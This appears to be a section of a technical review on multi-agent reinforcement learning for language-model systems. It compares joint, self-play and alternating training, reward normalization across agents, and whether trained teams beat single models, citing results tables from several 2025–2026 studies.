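In *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a question-answering system whose stages depend on one another. A rewriter splits the question into simpler ones, a fixed search engine finds documents, a selector picks the useful ones, and a generator writes the answer. The three learning modules share one network with 8 billion parameters. They all receive the same reward, the F1 score, which measures how well the words of the final answer overlap with those of the correct one. Each module also receives a penalty for its own mistakes, such as producing more than four sub-questions.

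The researchers trained the modules on example outputs, then trained them jointly with multi-agent PPO. The table shows F1 scores on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, before and after the joint training.

| Learning modules | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | 2WikiMultihopQA, before | 2WikiMultihopQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector and generator | 43.1 | 47.1 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
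| Rewriter and generator | 45.0 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| All three | 44.7 | 48.3 | 43.0 | 46.4 |

Joint training helped every version, but adding a selector to the rewriter and generator raised the final score by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. When Chen and colleagues kept all three modules but left one out of the joint training, leaving out the selector did the least harm. They suggest that the generator had learned to ignore irrelevant documents by itself.

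Training all three modules together also gave the fastest rise in reward per training sample, so drift did not cancel the benefit. Drift may have stayed small because the modules started from a trained model, the reward penalised them for moving far from it, and the selector could output only document numbers and a few fixed words. The study has no run with alternating updates, so its results don't show how much drift remained.

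### Playing against oneself or against a fixed model

In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one model learned by playing both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker, and a negotiation game. The researchers then tested it on mathematics and general reasoning questions not used in training. The average score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent across eight benchmarks. The same model averaged 39.7 per cent when it was trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

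In other runs, the learner trained against opponents that never changed. Random opponents made training collapse. Against two fixed language models, the learner improved at first and then levelled off.

| Training step | Win rate against a fixed Gemini model | Win rate in self-play against its version from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 per cent | 52.3 per cent |
| 128 | 37.5 per cent | 51.7 per cent |
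| 384 | 62.5 per cent | 50.9 per cent |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the learner had found ways to exploit the fixed opponent. A weak learning signal probably explains only the slow start, because under the Elo formula the signal at a win rate of 62.5 per cent is still 94 per cent as strong as it would be against an equal opponent. Repeatedly facing the same style of play seems a better explanation for the later plateau. Self-play may also have supplied more data, since the model learns from both players' moves.

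Models with more prior training gained much less. One already trained to follow instructions gained 2.0 points, and one already trained for reasoning gained 1.4.

Self-play worked only with a separate baseline for each role in each game. The first player in noughts and crosses wins more often, so a win by that player is weaker evidence of good play. Without these baselines, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, its text shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its benchmark score fell from 44 to 40 per cent. The advantage of moving first would exist even between players that had stopped learning, so the separate baselines reduce noise but do not address the drift caused by learning opponents.

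### Putting each agent's signal on its own scale

GRPO can run into a similar problem when agents take part in different numbers of attempts. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, show that using one average and one standard deviation for the whole team multiplies the typical squared size of agent k's gradient by roughly

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²,

where μ and σ are the team's average reward and standard deviation, and μₖ and σₖ are the same figures for the attempts in which agent k acted.

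Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed, and the search agent acts in only two of them, one success and one failure. If the signal is normalized with the team's average and standard deviation, the agent gets +0.38 for the success and −2.65 for the failure. The factor, which is the mean square of these two values, is 3.6, and on average the signal discourages whatever the search agent did. If the signal is normalized with the agent's own average and standard deviation, the two values are +1 and −1, and the factor is 1.

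The researchers tested this remedy in a search system with a verifier, a search agent and an answer agent. The scores are average accuracies over 16 attempts per question.

| Model size and networks | One agent, GRPO | Team, one common scale | Team, separate scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, shared | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| 3 billion, separate | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| 7 billion, shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
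| 7 billion, separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

When the agents were separate 7-billion-parameter networks with one shared scale, the system learned never to call the search agent. Separate scales prevented this, but the team then beat the single agent by only 1.7 points. Feng and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.2 per cent on search tasks, but most of it comes from this one failure, and without it the improvement is 4.8 per cent. The mismatch in scale would also arise with frozen partners, so the result is not evidence about drift.

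### Noise in teams of three and nine

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of cross-agent noise in language models. Several agents answer the same mathematics problem separately, a router picks one answer, and the team earns 1 if that answer is correct. Suppose nine agents are each right half the time and the router picks at random. An agent that gets its answer right raises the team's expected reward by only 0.11, while the reward's standard deviation is 0.5.

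A contribution signal removes much of this noise. For each agent, it estimates how much the expected reward would fall if the router could not pick that agent's answer. With three agents, the gradient noise under this signal before training was 41 per cent of the noise under the shared reward. The figure was 15 per cent with six agents and 9 per cent with nine.

With three agents, less noise did not lead to better learning. Agents trained on the shared reward gained 4.6 percentage points in accuracy, and those trained on two kinds of contribution signal gained 3.3 and 3.4 points. All four predictions that Ben-Gal and Tong had registered for this experiment failed.

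In an experiment with nine agents, identical copies of a role were trained side by side in the same team, each on a different signal. The copies had the same partners, so any drift affected them equally. At the three lowest learning rates, the copy trained on the contribution signal beat the copy trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest of these three rates, 4 of 10 copies trained on the shared reward collapsed, ending more than 5 points below the untrained model, while none trained on the contribution signal did. A simpler rule that rewards only the agent whose answer the router picked did almost as well as the contribution signal, and the difference between the two may be due to chance.

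### Simultaneous or alternating updates

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, built a game in which policy drift directly changes the reward. Several players summarise the same text, but one, the spy, receives a damaged copy. The players then read all the summaries and vote on who the spy is. Players earn a reward for voting correctly, and a summary earns less the more votes it attracts. If the voters' policy changes, the same summary can earn a different reward.

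A model with 8 billion parameters still reached win rates of 75.4 per cent on summarising and 77.3 per cent on creative writing, tasks on which earlier self-play methods gained only slightly. The model therefore learned even though its reward changed with the voters.

Freezing one policy while the other learns keeps the reward rule fixed for a while, but this can fail if each phase is long. In *JoMoHa* (2026), one policy writes a harness, the program that surrounds a model and manages its work, and another policy carries out tasks inside it. With long alternating phases, performance first rose and then fell. *JoMoHa* tested saved versions of the task model with and without the same fixed harness and found that performance fell because the task model itself had become less capable and the old harness had become more harmful to it. On one task, a later version finished in 14 turns without the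 harness but ran into the 50-turn limit with it.

This comes close to observing drift directly, because the harness stayed the same and only its partner changed. *JoMoHa* addresses the drift by coordinating the two policies' learning throughout training instead of relying on alternation alone.

### Does a trained team beat one trained model?

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single models in 36 training runs. The runs covered models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, mathematics and programming tasks, and shared and separate adapters. The table shows the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics with separate adapters.

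| Arrangement | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one answer | 25.9 | 49.9 |
| Three voters and an aggregator | 31.2 | 50.9 |
| A planner, three workers and a writer | 32.1 | 55.5 |
| A generator and an evaluator that can ask for revisions | 28.7 | 57.6 |

All three teams improved and beat a single answer from the single model. But when Zeng and colleagues put the model that had trained alone into every role, it matched or beat the trained voting and planning teams. Those two teams' advantage came from making several attempts, as in the comparisons in *PACE*, and their models gained nothing from learning together.

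Only the generator and evaluator learned something that a model trained alone did not, which was how to continue an answer past the limit of 5,120 tokens. The evaluator learned to send back unfinished answers, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. Giving the single model a longer limit closed most of its gap with the team at the two larger sizes. In programming, the 4-billion-parameter team scored 30.3, below the single model's 33.3.

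*Stronger-MAS* (2025) reports better results for teams. A single model that repeatedly revised its own answers did no better than one that answered once, and often did worse, while teams with different roles improved. These results may differ from Zeng and colleagues' because their retries mostly helped when an answer was unfinished, whereas revising a finished answer can also make it worse.

Some of Zeng and colleagues' teams got worse after reaching their best score. They attribute this to drift, by which they mean that a network wanders off course, not that its partners change. In the setup with separate adapters, the three voters shared one adapter and the aggregator had its own. The voters' adapter took three optimiser steps per round, while the aggregator's took one. Merging the three steps into one delayed the decline. A control with a single role and no team also declined, so the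 problem can occur without other learners. None of the 36 runs was repeated, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

There is little evidence on how the number of learners affects results. *Co-RL* (2026) rewards each model for agreeing with the majority vote of a partner model that is also learning. Moving from two models to three could improve results further, although the reward rule kept changing as the partners learned. The third model came from a different family, so variety may have mattered more than number. In *Maestro* (2025), gains levelled off and then fell slightly beyond four agents, because redundant answers made it harder to select the right one.

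### Ideas that language-model research has borrowed

Cross-agent noise, mismatched reward scales and the benefit of improving opponents all appear in these experiments, and *JoMoHa* offers some evidence of harm from drift. Other ideas from games and robotics have been tested less on language models. *EviDARL* (2026) trains one agent to gather evidence from tables and another to reason about it, and freezes each in turn on the grounds that simultaneous updates are unstable. *SAT* (2026) updates agents one after another and adapts the guarantee of steady improvement from Kuba and colleagues' work. *TeamTR* (2026) also builds on that work and limits how far each policy may move. Such a guarantee shows that careful sequential updates can protect a team's return, but it does not measure how much simultaneous updates harm language models.

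Developers also avoid the problem by training only one agent. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the cheapest and most common approach is to train only the orchestrator, which assigns the work, and keep the other agents frozen. Zeng and colleagues note that the developers of the Kimi K2.5 model did this to avoid instability and the difficulty of telling how much each agent contributed to a result. The frozen agents cannot improve, and the approach doesn't show whether joint training would have been unstable.

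The theory of random games predicts that learning becomes less likely to settle as more players affect one another. These experiments cannot test that prediction, because even the team of nine had only six learners, and those learners answered without seeing each other's work.
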